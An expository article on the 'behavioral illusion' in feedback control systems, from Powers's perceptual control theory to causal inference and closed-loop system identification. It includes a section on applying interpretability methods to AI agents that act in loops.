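# The Behavioral Illusion: Open-Loop Causal Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems

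## What the behavioral illusion is

The behavioral illusion is the error of treating the form of a control system's response to a disturbance as a fact about the system itself, when that form depends mostly on the environment through which the system acts. A control system is a person, animal or machine that acts to hold some sensed quantity steady, and so responds to whatever disturbs that quantity. William T. Powers, a medical physicist who worked on psychology as an independent scholar, described the error in the 1970s as part of what became perceptual control theory, the view that organisms act to control what they perceive.

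Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, illustrated the behavioral illusion with a bird whose eyes cannot move in its head. When a bug crosses the bird's line of sight, the head turns to follow, and its angle matches the bug's almost perfectly. The explanation that comes to mind is a precise causal chain in which the bug's image on the retina excites nerves and the nerves drive the neck muscles, turning the head just as far as the bug has moved.

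If the bird's head keeps pace with the bug, the bug's image stays in the same place on the retina, apart from small unsystematic movements. This is a problem for the causal chain from bug to retina to head, because the bug can affect the bird only through the retina. The head follows the bug very precisely, even though the only signal that could guide it hardly changes.

The chain leaves out that the head moves the image too. The bug shifts the image one way, the head shifts it back, and both happen at once. A system whose actions change what it senses next forms a closed loop with its surroundings; in an open loop the actions have no such effect. Six terms describe the loop:

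| Symbol | Term | Meaning | In the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | input | the quantity the system senses and can affect by acting | position of the bug's image on the retina |
| o | output | the system's action, as an outsider measures it | angle of the head |
| d | disturbance | every influence on the input other than the system's own output | movement of the bug |
| r | reference value | the value at which the system acts to keep its input | the spot on the retina where the bird keeps the image |
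| G | gain of the system function | how the system turns the gap between r and i into output | nerves and muscles between eye and neck |
| F | gain of the feedback function | how the environment turns output into a change of input | optics: a one-degree turn of the head shifts the image by one degree |

A controlled variable is an input that the system holds near its reference value against disturbances, as the bird does with the image. The product of the two gains, GF, is the loop gain, and the larger it is, the better the system holds its input. With a loop gain of 30, roughly the lowest Powers estimated for practiced people steering a cursor, only about 3 percent of a disturbance remains in the input.

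When the loop gain is large, the output must cancel the disturbance, so it is roughly (r − d)/F, which does not depend on G. For a bird tracking a bug, the optics require the head to turn one degree to cancel each degree of bug movement. The bird's nerves and muscles may be nonlinear, and their properties may drift over time, but as long as G stays large, the plot of head angle against bug angle will be a straight line. That line reflects the optics, so an experimenter who attributes it to the bird's nervous system is mistaken.

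### The claim about experiments

Before Powers made the argument about birds, he made it in *A Feedback Model for Behavior* (1971) by reanalyzing an experiment in which rats pressed a lever to avoid electric shocks. His graphs showed that a 1,400 percent change in a rat's sensitivity to shock would change its rate of pressing by only 37 percent. He concluded that such experiments reveal more about the apparatus than about the rats. *Feedback: Beyond Behaviorism* (1973), published in *Science*, argued more generally that once an observer knows which quantity an organism controls, the law connecting stimulus and response follows from the physics of the surroundings.

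William Baum, a psychologist at Harvard, objected in the same journal that Powers was attacking an outdated behaviorism, since behaviorists had long considered it basic that behavior and its consequences form a feedback system. Powers answered that the observed relation between stimulus and response contains "almost no information about the behaving system", and that if control theory was right, behaviorism had been "in the grip of a powerful illusion" from its beginnings. Baum was right that behaviorists knew about the loop, but he did not address Powers's complaint about what the loop does to their data. The phrase "a behavioral illusion" appears as a heading in the 1978 article.

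Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, used the argument to criticize how psychologists generally do research. In the typical experiment, a researcher varies something in the environment (the independent variable), measures some behavior (the dependent variable), holds everything else constant, and takes the relation between the two as evidence of how the organism converts one into the other. Behaviorists did this with the size of a reward and the speed at which an animal ran. Cognitive psychologists did it with the angle between two drawings of an object and the time people took to call them the same. Marken argues that this method assumes an open loop, with causation running one way from environment to behavior. If the loop is closed, the experimenter's variable is a disturbance to something the subject controls. A clean relation will still appear, so the researcher cannot tell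 from it which kind of system produced it.

His example is a cyclist who brakes for a pedestrian. The rider controls the perception of coming to a stop, the pedestrian is the disturbance, and the squeeze on the brakes is the output. On a wet road the same squeeze has a different effect, so the relation between pedestrian and squeeze changes. The rider appears to have become more responsive, although only the road has changed.

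The claim has two parts, each of which leads researchers into a different mistake. First, the correlation between input and output vanishes. In Powers's tracking tasks it was normally below .1, so anyone screening for causes would have discarded the input, the only variable through which the subject could have known what to do. Second, the relation between disturbance and output reflects the feedback function, which is a property of the environment, but the researcher sees a strong, regular effect and attributes it to the system.

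A control system's output can mirror the disturbance even when the correlation between input and output doesn't vanish. If a system responded instantly, without noise and in strict proportion to its error, its input and output would be perfectly correlated, however little the input moved, and its output would still mirror the disturbance. The vanishing correlation therefore depends on timing and noise as well as on loop gain, and the mirroring is the more robust effect.

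"Almost no information" also goes a little too far. The plot of head against bug does show that the bird is controlling something, and Powers allowed that an experiment on an animal working for food can show that the animal controls its rate of food and at what level. But when control is good, the plot cannot reveal G. *Behavioral illusions* (Marken, Kennaway and Gulrez, 2022) defines the illusion with similar care, as a regularity of behavior that appears to reflect an organism's functional characteristics when it does not. Marken had earlier concluded, more harshly, that there can be no more compromise between the open-loop and closed-loop approaches than between flat-earthers and round-earthers. That doesn't follow, because varying a stimulus and measuring the response is still a sound way to learn how the stimulus affects the response in that environment, even though it is unsound to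 infer from this how the organism works inside.

### Finding out what a system controls

Powers's alternative is the test for the controlled variable. The researcher picks a variable the system might be controlling, calculates how far a disturbance would move it if the system did nothing, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable moves much less than predicted because the system's actions cancel the effect, it remains a candidate. As a last check, the researcher blocks the system's perception of the variable, which should end the control.

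The 1973 article gives the example of a soldier standing at attention and hypothesizes that he controls the vertical position of his arm. A sideways force of one kilogram should lift a limp arm to about 30 degrees, so if the arm moves only one degree, the soldier is resisting. Suppose an officer then orders him to point at a passing helicopter. He still resists brief pushes on his arm, but over some seconds the arm drifts upward and sideways, while the angle between the arm and the line of sight to the helicopter stays constant. Powers concluded that one loop sets the reference value of another. The soldier controls his arm's position only in order to point, so a researcher who tested the arm alone would find a real controlled variable but miss the goal it serves.

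According to Marken, critics replied that the test reveals nothing an ordinary experiment would miss. They argued that if a furnace cuts back when a heater is placed near the thermostat, the experimenter has learned that the thermostat controls temperature. Marken answers that a system controlling humidity could show the same relation between heater and furnace. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to observe temperature and humidity directly and see which one stays stable.

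People are bad at telling what someone is trying to do by watching their movements. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed volunteers a video of two people whose pens pulled on opposite ends of a knotted pair of rubber bands over a whiteboard. One man had been told to keep the knot over a dot, so he moved his pen to oppose every movement of the other pen, leaving an elaborate scribble. None of the 102 viewers who tried to guess his instruction got it right, and many thought he had been told to draw something. In an online version, 13 percent of 203 first-time viewers were correct. Telling people to watch the knot barely helped, with 5 of 40 succeeding, compared with 4 of 39 who had been told to watch the pen. The viewers mistook a by-product of resisting disturbances for the man's purpose, an error closely related to the behavioral illusion.

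### The same question about AI agents

Researchers who study artificial neural networks have an advantage over psychologists because they can read and overwrite all of a network's activations, the internal values it computes.

Attribution assigns shares of a model's output to its inputs, internal parts or earlier steps. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether a text is harmful, from the network's activations. A probe can succeed by using information that the network never uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) shares this limitation with the wider literature. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also urge caution about what the presence of information in a network can prove on its own.

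Activation patching goes further because it intervenes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as replacing some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observing the effect on the output. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. If inserting an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run shifts the answer toward Paris, that activation was sufficient to shift the answer in that context.

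Some authors use "causal tracing" as another name for patching. According to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the term refers more narrowly to the method Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, in which researchers corrupt the input with noise, restore chosen activations from the clean run, and measure how much of the original answer comes back. In the formal definition in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), the researcher changes one internal object and holds all other causal factors constant.

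A model that answers one question and stops easily meets that condition, but an AI agent's actions affect its later inputs. A language model that calls tools reads the results of its last call before it makes the next one, and a game-playing network sees a board that its own moves have changed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes an agent as a closed-loop process built around an open-loop model. The harness is the software that feeds the results of each action back to the model. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) makes the related point that when two agents take each other's actions as input, the conditional probabilities observed in the joint process may not match the rule either agent uses to choose its actions.

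Suppose a language model runs a web service and has to keep the response time at a fixed level by adding and removing servers. Traffic rises and falls, the number of servers follows it, and the response time stays almost flat. Someone reading the logs could conclude that the agent aims to match servers to traffic. But the number of servers it adds for a given rise in traffic depends on how much one server can handle. If faster machines are installed, the agent's apparent rule changes, though the model itself has not. If a cache then absorbs most of the requests, traffic can double without the agent adding any servers. Attribution or patching might lead researchers to the same wrong goal. Powers and Marken wrote about organisms, so extending their argument to interpretability methods is an inference from the structure of the loop, and no experiment has yet tested it directly.

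People already use these methods to look for goals. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found 122 attention heads (components that carry information from earlier text to later text) in a coding model whose outputs encode the next sub-task. When they transplanted those outputs into the model's processing of a program in another language, the model usually carried out the same operation there. On their account, the model keeps rereading the task, compares it with the progress visible in the text so far, and works on what remains. The task, the progress and the remaining work look a good deal like a reference value, an input and the gap between them. But the bird's reference value is inside the bird, whereas the model's task description arrives in the same stream of text as everything else it senses, and this difference matters for attribution.

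The researchers' criteria for a goal include persistence through time. They treat persistence despite obstacles separately, and models of the size they studied do not robustly show it. In control theory, an obstacle is a disturbance, and resistance to disturbances is the main evidence that a reference value exists. The experiments therefore identify an internal cause of the model's next action but do not establish whether the model would counteract disturbances to the outcome.

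A patch inside a single step, with the input fixed, opens the loop and measures something about G, which the psychologists' experiments could not do. But we can know how an agent reacts at one step without knowing r or which of the many quantities in its input it would act to hold steady.

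## How a feedback loop makes output mirror the disturbance

The mirroring follows from two equations, o = G(r − i) for the system and i = Fo + d for its surroundings. Because o and i depend on each other, the equations must be solved together.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives i = GF(r − i) + d. Collecting the terms in i gives

i = (GFr + d) / (1 + GF)

and putting this back into o = G(r − i) gives

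o = G(r − d) / (1 + GF).

Suppose the reference value is 0, G is 30, F is 1 and the disturbance is 10. The input is then 10/31, or 0.32, and the output is −30 times that, or −9.68. These values satisfy the second equation, because −9.68 + 10 = 0.32. The output nearly equals the disturbance with its sign reversed, although the input stays close to zero.

As GF grows, the 1 in the denominators matters less and less. The input approaches r and the output approaches (r − d)/F. G drops out because it appears both above and below the line. With r = 0, the slope of output on disturbance is −G/(1 + GF), and the share of the disturbance that still reaches the input is 1/(1 + GF):

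| System's gain G | Environment's gain F | Slope of output on disturbance | Share of disturbance reaching the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | −0.97 | 0.03 |
| 60 | 1 | −0.98 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 0.5 | −1.88 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

Doubling the system's gain G from 30 to 60 changes the slope by less than 2 percent. Halving the environment's gain F nearly doubles the slope, just as a wet road makes the cyclist squeeze the brakes harder. For small changes, a 1 percent rise in G steepens the slope by 1/(1 + GF) percent, and a 1 percent rise in F flattens it by GF/(1 + GF) percent. These two percentages always add up to 1, so as the system's influence on the slope shrinks, the environment's grows by the same amount.

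Engineers rely on this when they build amplifiers. *Properties and Modeling of Feedback Systems*, a textbook chapter from MIT OpenCourseWare, describes an amplifier whose forward part contains components with gain that varies with age and operating conditions, while its feedback part uses stable, precisely known components. A forward gain of 1,000 and a feedback gain of 0.1 produce an overall gain of 9.9, and a small percentage change in the forward gain shrinks to less than a hundredth of its size. The chapter then adds a crude output stage whose gain falls to a tenth at high voltages, which lowers the overall gain only from 9.9 to 9.1. At still higher voltages the stage saturates, and feedback no longer helps because the output can't increase any further.

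Feedback hides an amplifier's forward part from outside observers, as its designer intends. By the same arithmetic, it hides the forward part of an animal, which is the part a psychologist wants to study.

### How the correlation between input and output disappears

In the equations so far, output is exactly −G times the input when r = 0, so the two are perfectly correlated. Real sensors make errors. Let m be a small sensing error unrelated to the disturbance, so that the system acts on i + m and o = G(r − i − m). Solving the pair of equations again, with r = 0, gives

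i = (d − GFm) / (1 + GF)

o = −G(d + m) / (1 + GF).

A positive disturbance raises the input and lowers the output, while a positive sensing error lowers both. The disturbance therefore contributes −G/(1 + GF)² times its variance to the covariance of input and output, and the sensing error contributes +G × GF/(1 + GF)² times its own variance. These contributions cancel when the variance of the disturbance is GF times that of the sensing error. With GF = 30, they cancel when the standard deviation of the sensing error is 1/√30, or about 18 percent, of the disturbance's.

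At that point the correlation between input and output is exactly zero. The output is still proportional to d + m, and m has only a thirtieth of the variance of d, so output and disturbance correlate at −√(30/31) ≈ −0.98.

An exact zero requires one particular noise level, but the correlation is already weak well before that. For G = 30 and F = 1, the formulas give:

| Noise, as a share of the disturbance's standard deviation | Correlation of output and input | Correlation of output and disturbance | System's gain as estimated from output against input |
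|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.000 | 30 |
| 5% | −0.51 | −0.999 | 8.5 |
| 10% | −0.22 | −0.995 | 2.1 |
| 18% | 0.00 | −0.984 | 0 |
| 30% | +0.18 | −0.958 | −0.6 |

The last column gives the gain a researcher would estimate by fitting a straight line to output against input. With 5 percent noise, the estimate is less than a third of the true gain, and with 30 percent noise it has the wrong sign.

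This effect comes from the loop, not from the noise alone. If the same system with the same 18 percent noise has no effect on its own input, then F = 0 and i = d. Input and output then correlate at −0.98, and the fitted line recovers a gain of 30. The sensing error adds scatter but doesn't bias the line, because it no longer feeds back into the input.

With the loop closed, the input also holds very little trace of the disturbance. *Performance*, a set of university lecture slides by Lanari, gives the standard result that a disturbance reaches the controlled variable in the proportion 1/(1 + L), where L is the loop gain, and sensing noise reaches it in the proportion L/(1 + L). Since the two proportions add up to 1, a loop can't suppress both at the same speed of variation. With L = 30 it lets through 3 percent of the disturbance and 97 percent of the noise. In the example with 18 percent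 noise, the disturbance accounts for only a thirty-first of the variance of the input, and most of the variance comes from the system's own sensing error, which the loop converts into movement.

Timing can remove the correlation between input and output even without noise. Many control systems accumulate their corrections, so the gap between reference and input sets how fast the output changes. A model roughly of this kind best fit the performance of Powers's human trackers. An output that stays within limits passes any given level going up about as often as going down, so its level is uncorrelated with its rate of change. If the reference is constant, that rate depends only on the input, so the input is also uncorrelated with the output. Kennaway (2015) simulated such a system in *When causation does not imply correlation* and obtained a correlation of 0.002.

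### Powers's general version

Nerves, muscles and most environments aren't linear, so Powers derived the result again without assuming linearity. He used a quasi-static approach, treating quantities that take time to change as if they settled at once. People do the same with a lever when they say one end goes down as the other goes up, ignoring the wave that travels along the bar.

Write the system function as o = S(i), where S can be any smooth curve. Write the effect of the output on the input as E(o), the effect of the disturbance as h(d), and so i = E(o) + h(d). Let i* and o* be the values that input and output take when the disturbance has no net effect. Powers expanded S and E as series around these values and factored each one, which amounts to using average slopes. U is the average slope of S between i* and the present input, and V is the average slope of E between o* and the present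 output. Then, with no approximation,

o − o* = U(i − i*)

i − i* = V(o − o*) + h(d).

U and V may change from moment to moment, but at any moment these equations have the same form as the linear pair. Their solution is

i − i* = h(d) / (1 − UV)

E(o) = i* + [UV / (1 − UV)] h(d).

The product UV is the loop gain with its sign kept, so in the linear case it equals −GF. When it is large and negative, the input stays at i* and E(o) becomes i* − h(d). The output must be whatever produces that effect through the environment, so it follows the inverse of the feedback function E. Without feedback, the output would be S applied to h(d). A researcher who plots output against disturbance gets a regular curve in either case, but with feedback the curve reflects the inverse of E and not S. Electronic engineers use this to build logarithmic amplifiers by putting a component with an exponential response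 in the feedback path. Powers's subjects likewise produced the inverse of the feedback function when he made it nonlinear in a tracking task.

The value i* differs slightly from the reference value r. Setting d = 0 in the linear solution gives i = GFr/(1 + GF), which is 3 percent short of r at a loop gain of 30. Powers (1989), in *Living Control Systems*, a collection that reprints his 1973 *Science* article, defines the reference level as the value of the controlled quantity at which the system makes no effort to correct it. This definition avoids the shortfall because, in the linear equations, o = 0 exactly when i = r, whatever G and F are.

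In his example, a soldier holds an arm out horizontally. The arm's weight is a constant disturbance, and the muscles push upward to match it. An experimenter who pushes up with a force equal to the weight should feel the muscles go slack while the arm stays where it is. That position is the reference level, and the experimenter can find it without knowing how strong or sensitive the soldier is. The loop therefore hides the system's gain far better than its reference level, which helps anyone trying to identify the system's goals.

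Powers sorted the relations between a system and its environment by the sign of UV.

He called the relation Type Z when the loop is open, meaning UV is zero because the output has no effect on the input. He thought this almost never held for living things, since nearly everything an organism does changes what it senses.

In Type P the loop gain, UV, is positive, so the system's action adds to the disturbance. A steady state exists only if UV stays below 1. At 0.5 the action adds an amount equal to the disturbance, at 0.9 nine times the disturbance, and at 0.99 ninety-nine times. A system at 0.99 would run away if its muscles became just over 1 percent stronger. Powers concluded that natural systems of this type must be rare. His argument is convincing for loops that amplify strongly, but it doesn't rule out weak positive loops, which would be stable.

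In Type N the loop gain is negative and the action opposes the disturbance. Powers expected this to be the usual case. Organisms are sensitive to small changes and their actions have large effects on what they sense, so the loop gain must be large. If it were large and positive, they would be visibly unstable, and they aren't.

The formula for how well the amplifier resists drift also shows how much an experiment can reveal about a system. A 1 percent change in the system's own gain changes its response to a disturbance by 1/(1 − UV) percent. Under Type Z that is 1 percent, so the response accurately reflects the system. Under Type P with UV at 0.5 it is 2 percent, so the response exaggerates differences between systems. Under Type N with UV at −30 it is 0.03 percent, so two quite different systems respond almost alike. The behavioral illusion therefore occurs only under strong negative feedback.

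### Why a chain of stimulus and response gives the wrong answer

Because behavior unfolds in time, one could keep the ordinary cause-and-effect analysis and apply it repeatedly. Powers (1993) considered this approach in *The Dispute Over Control Theory*, using the example of a boiler attendant whose employer wants the steam pressure kept at 300 pounds per square inch. The gauge reading falls when someone in another building turns on a machine and rises when the attendant turns up the burner, so it is both a stimulus to the attendant and a result of what the attendant does. The usual solution is to treat these as alternating steps, in which the reading falls, the attendant turns up the burner, the pressure recovers, and the cycle begins again.

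When input and response are calculated in turn, the values keep growing in the earlier case, where G = 30, F = 1, r = 0 and the disturbance is 10. The input starts at 10, so the response is −300. That makes the input −290, so the next response is +8,700, and the one after that is −261,300. Powers showed that this turn-taking calculation settles only if the loop gain is smaller than 1 in size. A loop that weak would leave more than half of any disturbance uncorrected, so the calculation fails for every system that controls well.

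The calculation left out the time that outputs take to change. Powers corrected it by letting the output move only a fraction K of the way toward its newly computed value at each step. With K = 1/31, the output in the example reaches −9.68 in a single step. With a smaller K, it approaches −9.68 gradually. Between 1/31 and 2/31 it overshoots and then converges, and beyond 2/31 the swings grow without limit. Whenever the output settles, it settles on the value that the simultaneous equations give. Powers concluded that treating behavior as instantaneous events passing around a loop gives wrong answers, however short the steps, unless the calculation limits how fast the output can change.

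He was right about systems with smooth, continuous outputs, but steps aren't always a mistake, because some systems do act in turns. One example is the language model that adds and removes servers. Suppose a surge in traffic requires 16 more servers, and each turn the model adds half of those still missing. It adds 8, then 4, then 2, then 1, so after four turns it is one server short. A more cautious model that added a quarter of the shortfall each turn would also end up at 16, but it would need about ten turns to get as close.

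Neither model reacts very strongly in any single turn. The correction becomes strong because each adjustment builds on the last, so a researcher who took the reaction at one turn as the gain would badly underestimate how well the loop controls its input. The mirroring depends on the gain over the whole time a disturbance lasts.

### Where the effect is weak

In the last row of the slope table, G and F both equal 1, and half of the disturbance reaches the input. From there, doubling the system's gain or halving the environment's gain steepens the slope from −0.50 to −0.67. The system and the environment influence the slope equally at this point, so the slope is partly evidence about each. No threshold separates loops that produce the illusion from loops that don't.

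The pupil of the eye is part of a real feedback loop with low gain. Bright light makes the pupil contract, which reduces the light that enters. Lawrence Stark, a professor of physiological optics, opened this loop with a beam narrow enough to pass through the pupil at any size, and found a loop gain of 0.16. At that gain, about 86 percent of a slow change in brightness still reaches the retina, and the pupil's response is 86 percent as large as it would be without feedback. Ignoring the loop would therefore cause an error of only 14 percent.

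A loop's gain also depends on how fast the disturbance changes. For a system that accumulates its corrections, the loop gain is inversely proportional to the disturbance's frequency. The frequency at which the gain falls to 1 is the crossover frequency, which a second MIT OpenCourseWare text treats as a crude measure of the range of frequencies the loop can handle. If the disturbance oscillates at a tenth of the crossover frequency, only about 10 percent of it reaches the input, and the output mirrors the disturbance. At ten times the crossover frequency, over 99 percent reaches the input, so the output hardly depends on F, and doubling the system's gain nearly doubles the output. The loop is effectively open for such fast disturbances, and the response again reflects the system's own properties.

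Powers held that the right time scale for seeing what a system controls is one on which its response to a sudden brief push looks like zero, so that every disturbance looks slow. This is a reasonable way to discover what the system controls, but the system's own properties are hardest to see under these conditions.

Higher gain would extend the range, but only up to a point, because signals take time to travel around the loop. By the time a correction takes effect, the error that triggered it may have passed. With enough gain, the overcorrection is larger than the original error, and the loop oscillates or runs away. Kennaway puts the limit for an accumulating controller at roughly one divided by the delay. Even a stable loop can amplify disturbances at some frequencies. Johansson, in the university course *Control Theory and Practice*, shows that this happens wherever the factor 1/(1 + loop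 gain), which has a phase as well as a size, exceeds 1 in magnitude. Near those frequencies the output doesn't cancel the disturbance, and (r − d)/F describes the output poorly.

The eye's focusing reflex shows both the trouble with delay and what an open-loop experiment gets right. In *Seeing the future*, Read, Kaspiris-Rousellis and colleagues (2022) model it as a loop in which the brain senses defocus, the difference between the focus an object requires and the lens's current focus, and adjusts the lens to reduce it. They put the total delay at 0.3 seconds and conclude that the brain copes by predicting how its commands will affect the lens instead of waiting for the result. In normal viewing the lens follows the object's distance, much as the bird's head follows the bug, and the close match is mostly due to optics.

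Experimenters can cut this loop in a living eye in two ways. They can have people look through a pinhole, which keeps the image about equally sharp whatever the lens does. The sensed defocus is then close to zero, and the lens drifts to its resting state. They can also measure the lens continuously and add its present focus to what the stimulus demands, so that the eye cannot reduce the blur. F is then zero, and the experimenter sets the input directly. A constant blur makes the lens keep adjusting until it reaches its limit, which Read and colleagues compare to a dog chasing its tail. This response shows that the controller builds up its output for as long as an error lasts, which could not be learned from the close match between lens and object.

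## Causal inference and system identification on data from feedback loops

Researchers often can't open a feedback loop as the vision researchers did with a pinhole. An unstable aircraft crashes without its pilot, and a factory loses money whenever it switches off its regulators. Researchers then have to rely on data recorded while the loop runs. Two fields have studied what can be learned from such data. Causal discovery, which draws on statistics and philosophy, uses correlations to infer which variables cause which. System identification, a branch of engineering, uses measured signals to estimate how a machine or a person turns input into output.

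### Faithfulness and its failure

Causal discovery connects causes to statistics through two assumptions. The causal Markov condition implies that correlated variables are causally connected in some way, for example by a common cause. Faithfulness is the assumption that causally linked variables are also statistically dependent. Without faithfulness, a procedure could not delete an arrow when two variables turn out to be independent, because a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables fits any data.

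Faithfulness can fail when two causal paths cancel. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, gives the example of exercise, which burns calories but also makes people eat more. If exercise changes the calorie balance directly by α and changes eating by β, and eating changes the balance by γ, the effects cancel only when α = −βγ. Defenders of faithfulness reply that this exact equality has probability zero if the three numbers can vary freely.

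Kennaway's simulated control system violates faithfulness without any such coincidence. Its output changes at a rate of 100 times the gap between reference and input, and its input is the sum of output and disturbance. He kept the reference at 0 and let the disturbance wander smoothly over periods of about a second, which is slow for a controller that settles in a hundredth of a second. Over 1,000 seconds, in steps of a millisecond, he obtained these correlations:

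| Pair | Does one act directly on the other? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| output and input | yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| output and disturbance | no, only through the input | −0.999 |
| input and disturbance | yes | 0.043 |

The 0.002 comes from the timing effect described in the previous section. The input sets how fast the output changes, and a variable x that stays within limits is uncorrelated with its own rate of change. If we measure x from its mean, the product of x and its rate of change is the rate at which x²/2 grows. The sum of these products over a recording is therefore the difference between x²/2 at the end and at the start. If x returns to where it began, the sum is zero. If x only stays within limits, so does the sum, and the average product shrinks toward zero as the recording gets longer. This is true for any controller gain and any form of disturbance, so changing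 them or collecting more data won't restore the correlation.

Kennaway compares this with a capacitor, where the current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage. Someone turning the power supply's dial controls the current completely, yet current and voltage have zero correlation. Plotting one against the other shows smooth loops if they are sampled quickly. When he sampled a randomly varying voltage so slowly that each value was independent of the last, the plot was a shapeless cloud, and no statistic could have recovered the connection from those samples.

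Kennaway treats the correlation of 0.043 between input and disturbance as indistinguishable from zero, since unrelated signals as slow as these often correlate by a few hundredths by chance. But this correlation is real. The disturbance equals the input minus the output, and the output is uncorrelated with the input, so the covariance of input and disturbance is just the variance of the input. Their correlation is therefore the standard deviation of the input divided by that of the disturbance. Kennaway's controller shrank the disturbance by a factor of 23.2, and 1/23.2 is 0.043. A better controller would make the correlation smaller.

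A standard discovery procedure deletes the link between any two variables that it finds independent. Given these three signals, if it treated 0.043 as zero, it would join the disturbance to the output and leave the input unconnected, although the input is the only signal the controller senses. With enough data to detect the 0.043, it would delete only the link between input and output. It would then point both remaining arrows at the disturbance, as if the controller and its input caused the disturbance. This second graph reproduces every independence in the data, so no test on the same data would show that it is wrong. In all of Kennaway's examples, the data were faithful to some causal graph but never to the real one.

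When he let the reference vary as well, the output correlated at 0.72 with the reference and at −0.72 with the disturbance. The output responds only to the gap between reference and input, but its correlation with that gap was −0.002.

Experiments are the usual remedy when correlations mislead. In causal theory, an ideal intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and overrides everything else that acts on it. Kennaway points out that a controlled variable resists this. In the loop with G = 30 and F = 1, a push of 1 moves the input by only 0.03, so the experimenter has only added another disturbance. Holding the input at 1 takes a push of 31, and the system pushes back with 30. This is far outside its normal range, so its behavior there may reveal little about how it ordinarily works.

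The dilemma is a little less strict than he makes it. An experimenter who could hold the input 0.03 away from its reference would see an output of about −0.9, an ordinary value, and could calculate G from it. The experimenter would need to know which variable to hold and to hold it very precisely. If the system accumulates its corrections, the experimenter must also measure quickly, because the output will keep growing as long as the gap lasts, as it did when a constant blur drove the eye's lens to its limit.

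### Models matched to a time scale

Kennaway concluded that no method that requires faithfulness can work on control systems, and that extending such methods to feedback wouldn't help. One of several attempts he reviewed, by Lacerda and colleagues (2008), allows causal cycles but excludes any variable that accumulates another over time, as the output of his controller does. They also advise sampling slowly enough for temporary effects to die out, which discards the only part of the data that shows the causal link.

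This criticism is sound for methods that look for correlations between the levels of variables. But in Kennaway's simulation, the change in output over each millisecond is −100 times the input times the length of the step, so the input and the change in output have a correlation of −1. A researcher who sampled fast enough and compared the input with changes in the output would find the link and the gain of 100. The failure to find the link comes from which variables are compared and how fast they are sampled, so it doesn't show that causal analysis of a control system is impossible.

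Weinberger accepts that such failures are widespread but argues that they do no harm if each causal model is used only at its own time scale. His example is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two heavy balls hang on arms from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward, and the rising arms close the steam valve. When a heavier load slows the engine, the arms drop and the valve opens.

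In a model of the first moments after a change, the engine's speed determines the angle of the arms. In a model of the settled state, the angle determines the speed. The steam has to match the load, so the load determines the valve opening and with it the angle of the arms, and the balls can stay at that angle at only one speed. Both models are correct at their own time scale. Faithfulness fails only if someone extends the short-term model until the engine has settled. The extended model has a causal path from a brief change in load to the speed a hundred time steps later, but the two are uncorrelated.

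Weinberger goes further and suggests that these failures make causal inference possible. Loops that restore equilibrium stop many small influences from spreading, so a model with few variables can be accurate. In a room with a thermostat, for example, he would not count switching on the oven as a cause of the room's long-run temperature.

His argument supports causal claims about the settled state, but not the inference that Powers objected to. A settled-state model of a control loop has an arrow from disturbance to output with a strength of about −1/F. That arrow is correct, because changing the disturbance does change the output by that much. The behavioral illusion occurs when a researcher takes the arrow's strength as a measure of G, which the settled-state model doesn't contain.

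Other researchers are building causal models for such systems. Weinberger points to Tineke Blom and Joris Mooij's 2023 work on "perfectly adapted" dynamical systems, which covers cases of homeostasis, and to the same group's causal constraints models. In a causal constraints model, each equation comes with the interventions under which it still holds. For Kennaway's controller at rest, one equation would be i = r, which still holds when the disturbance changes but fails when someone sets the output by hand. Weinberger leaves open whether these models are genuinely causal.

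*When Dependence Disappears* (2026) describes a different way for dependence to vanish. In a nonlinear system, the effect of one variable on another can change with the system's state, and even change sign. In the paper's example, predators reduce prey growth while the ecosystem is collapsing, but the relation reverses while it is recovering. If the system spends equal time in each phase, predator numbers and prey growth look almost unrelated in the pooled data. Exact independence is rare, but with a realistic amount of data, a very weak dependence looks the same as none.

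This mechanism can't be the main reason that good control hides a system's gain. If the gain changed sign, the system would push its input away from the reference value, unless the environment's response reversed at the same time. Kennaway's controller also has a constant gain, yet its correlation still vanishes. The 2026 paper discusses convergent cross mapping as a remedy. This method is used to find traces of one variable's history in the past values of another. It may reveal that two variables are connected, but it doesn't estimate how strongly the system responds.

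### Estimating the system's gain while the loop runs

Engineers met the same problem when they tried to model machines that were running under automatic control. Let n be noise in the output, meaning any variation that the input doesn't cause, and let the reference be 0. The system then follows o = −Gi + n, and its surroundings still follow i = Fo + d. Solving the two equations together gives

i = (d + Fn) / (1 + GF)

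o = (n − Gd) / (1 + GF).

The slope of a straight line fitted to output against input is their covariance divided by the variance of the input. If the disturbance and the noise are independent, the factors of 1 + GF cancel and the slope is

[F var(n) − G var(d)] / [var(d) + F² var(n)].

The slope is a weighted average of −G and 1/F. If only the disturbance varies, the slope is −G, which describes the system. If only the noise varies, the input changes by F times the change in output, so the slope is 1/F, which describes the environment. When both vary, the slope describes neither the system nor the environment. The sensing error in the previous section is the special case n = −Gm.

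Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976) warned in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* that in the extreme case, where only noise varies in the loop, correlation or spectral analysis gives the inverse of the feedback instead of the process under study. Enqvist's university lecture course *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems* gives the general formula at each frequency. Engineers usually know the controller and want to identify the machine, whereas psychologists want to identify the controller, but the algebra is the same with the roles exchanged.

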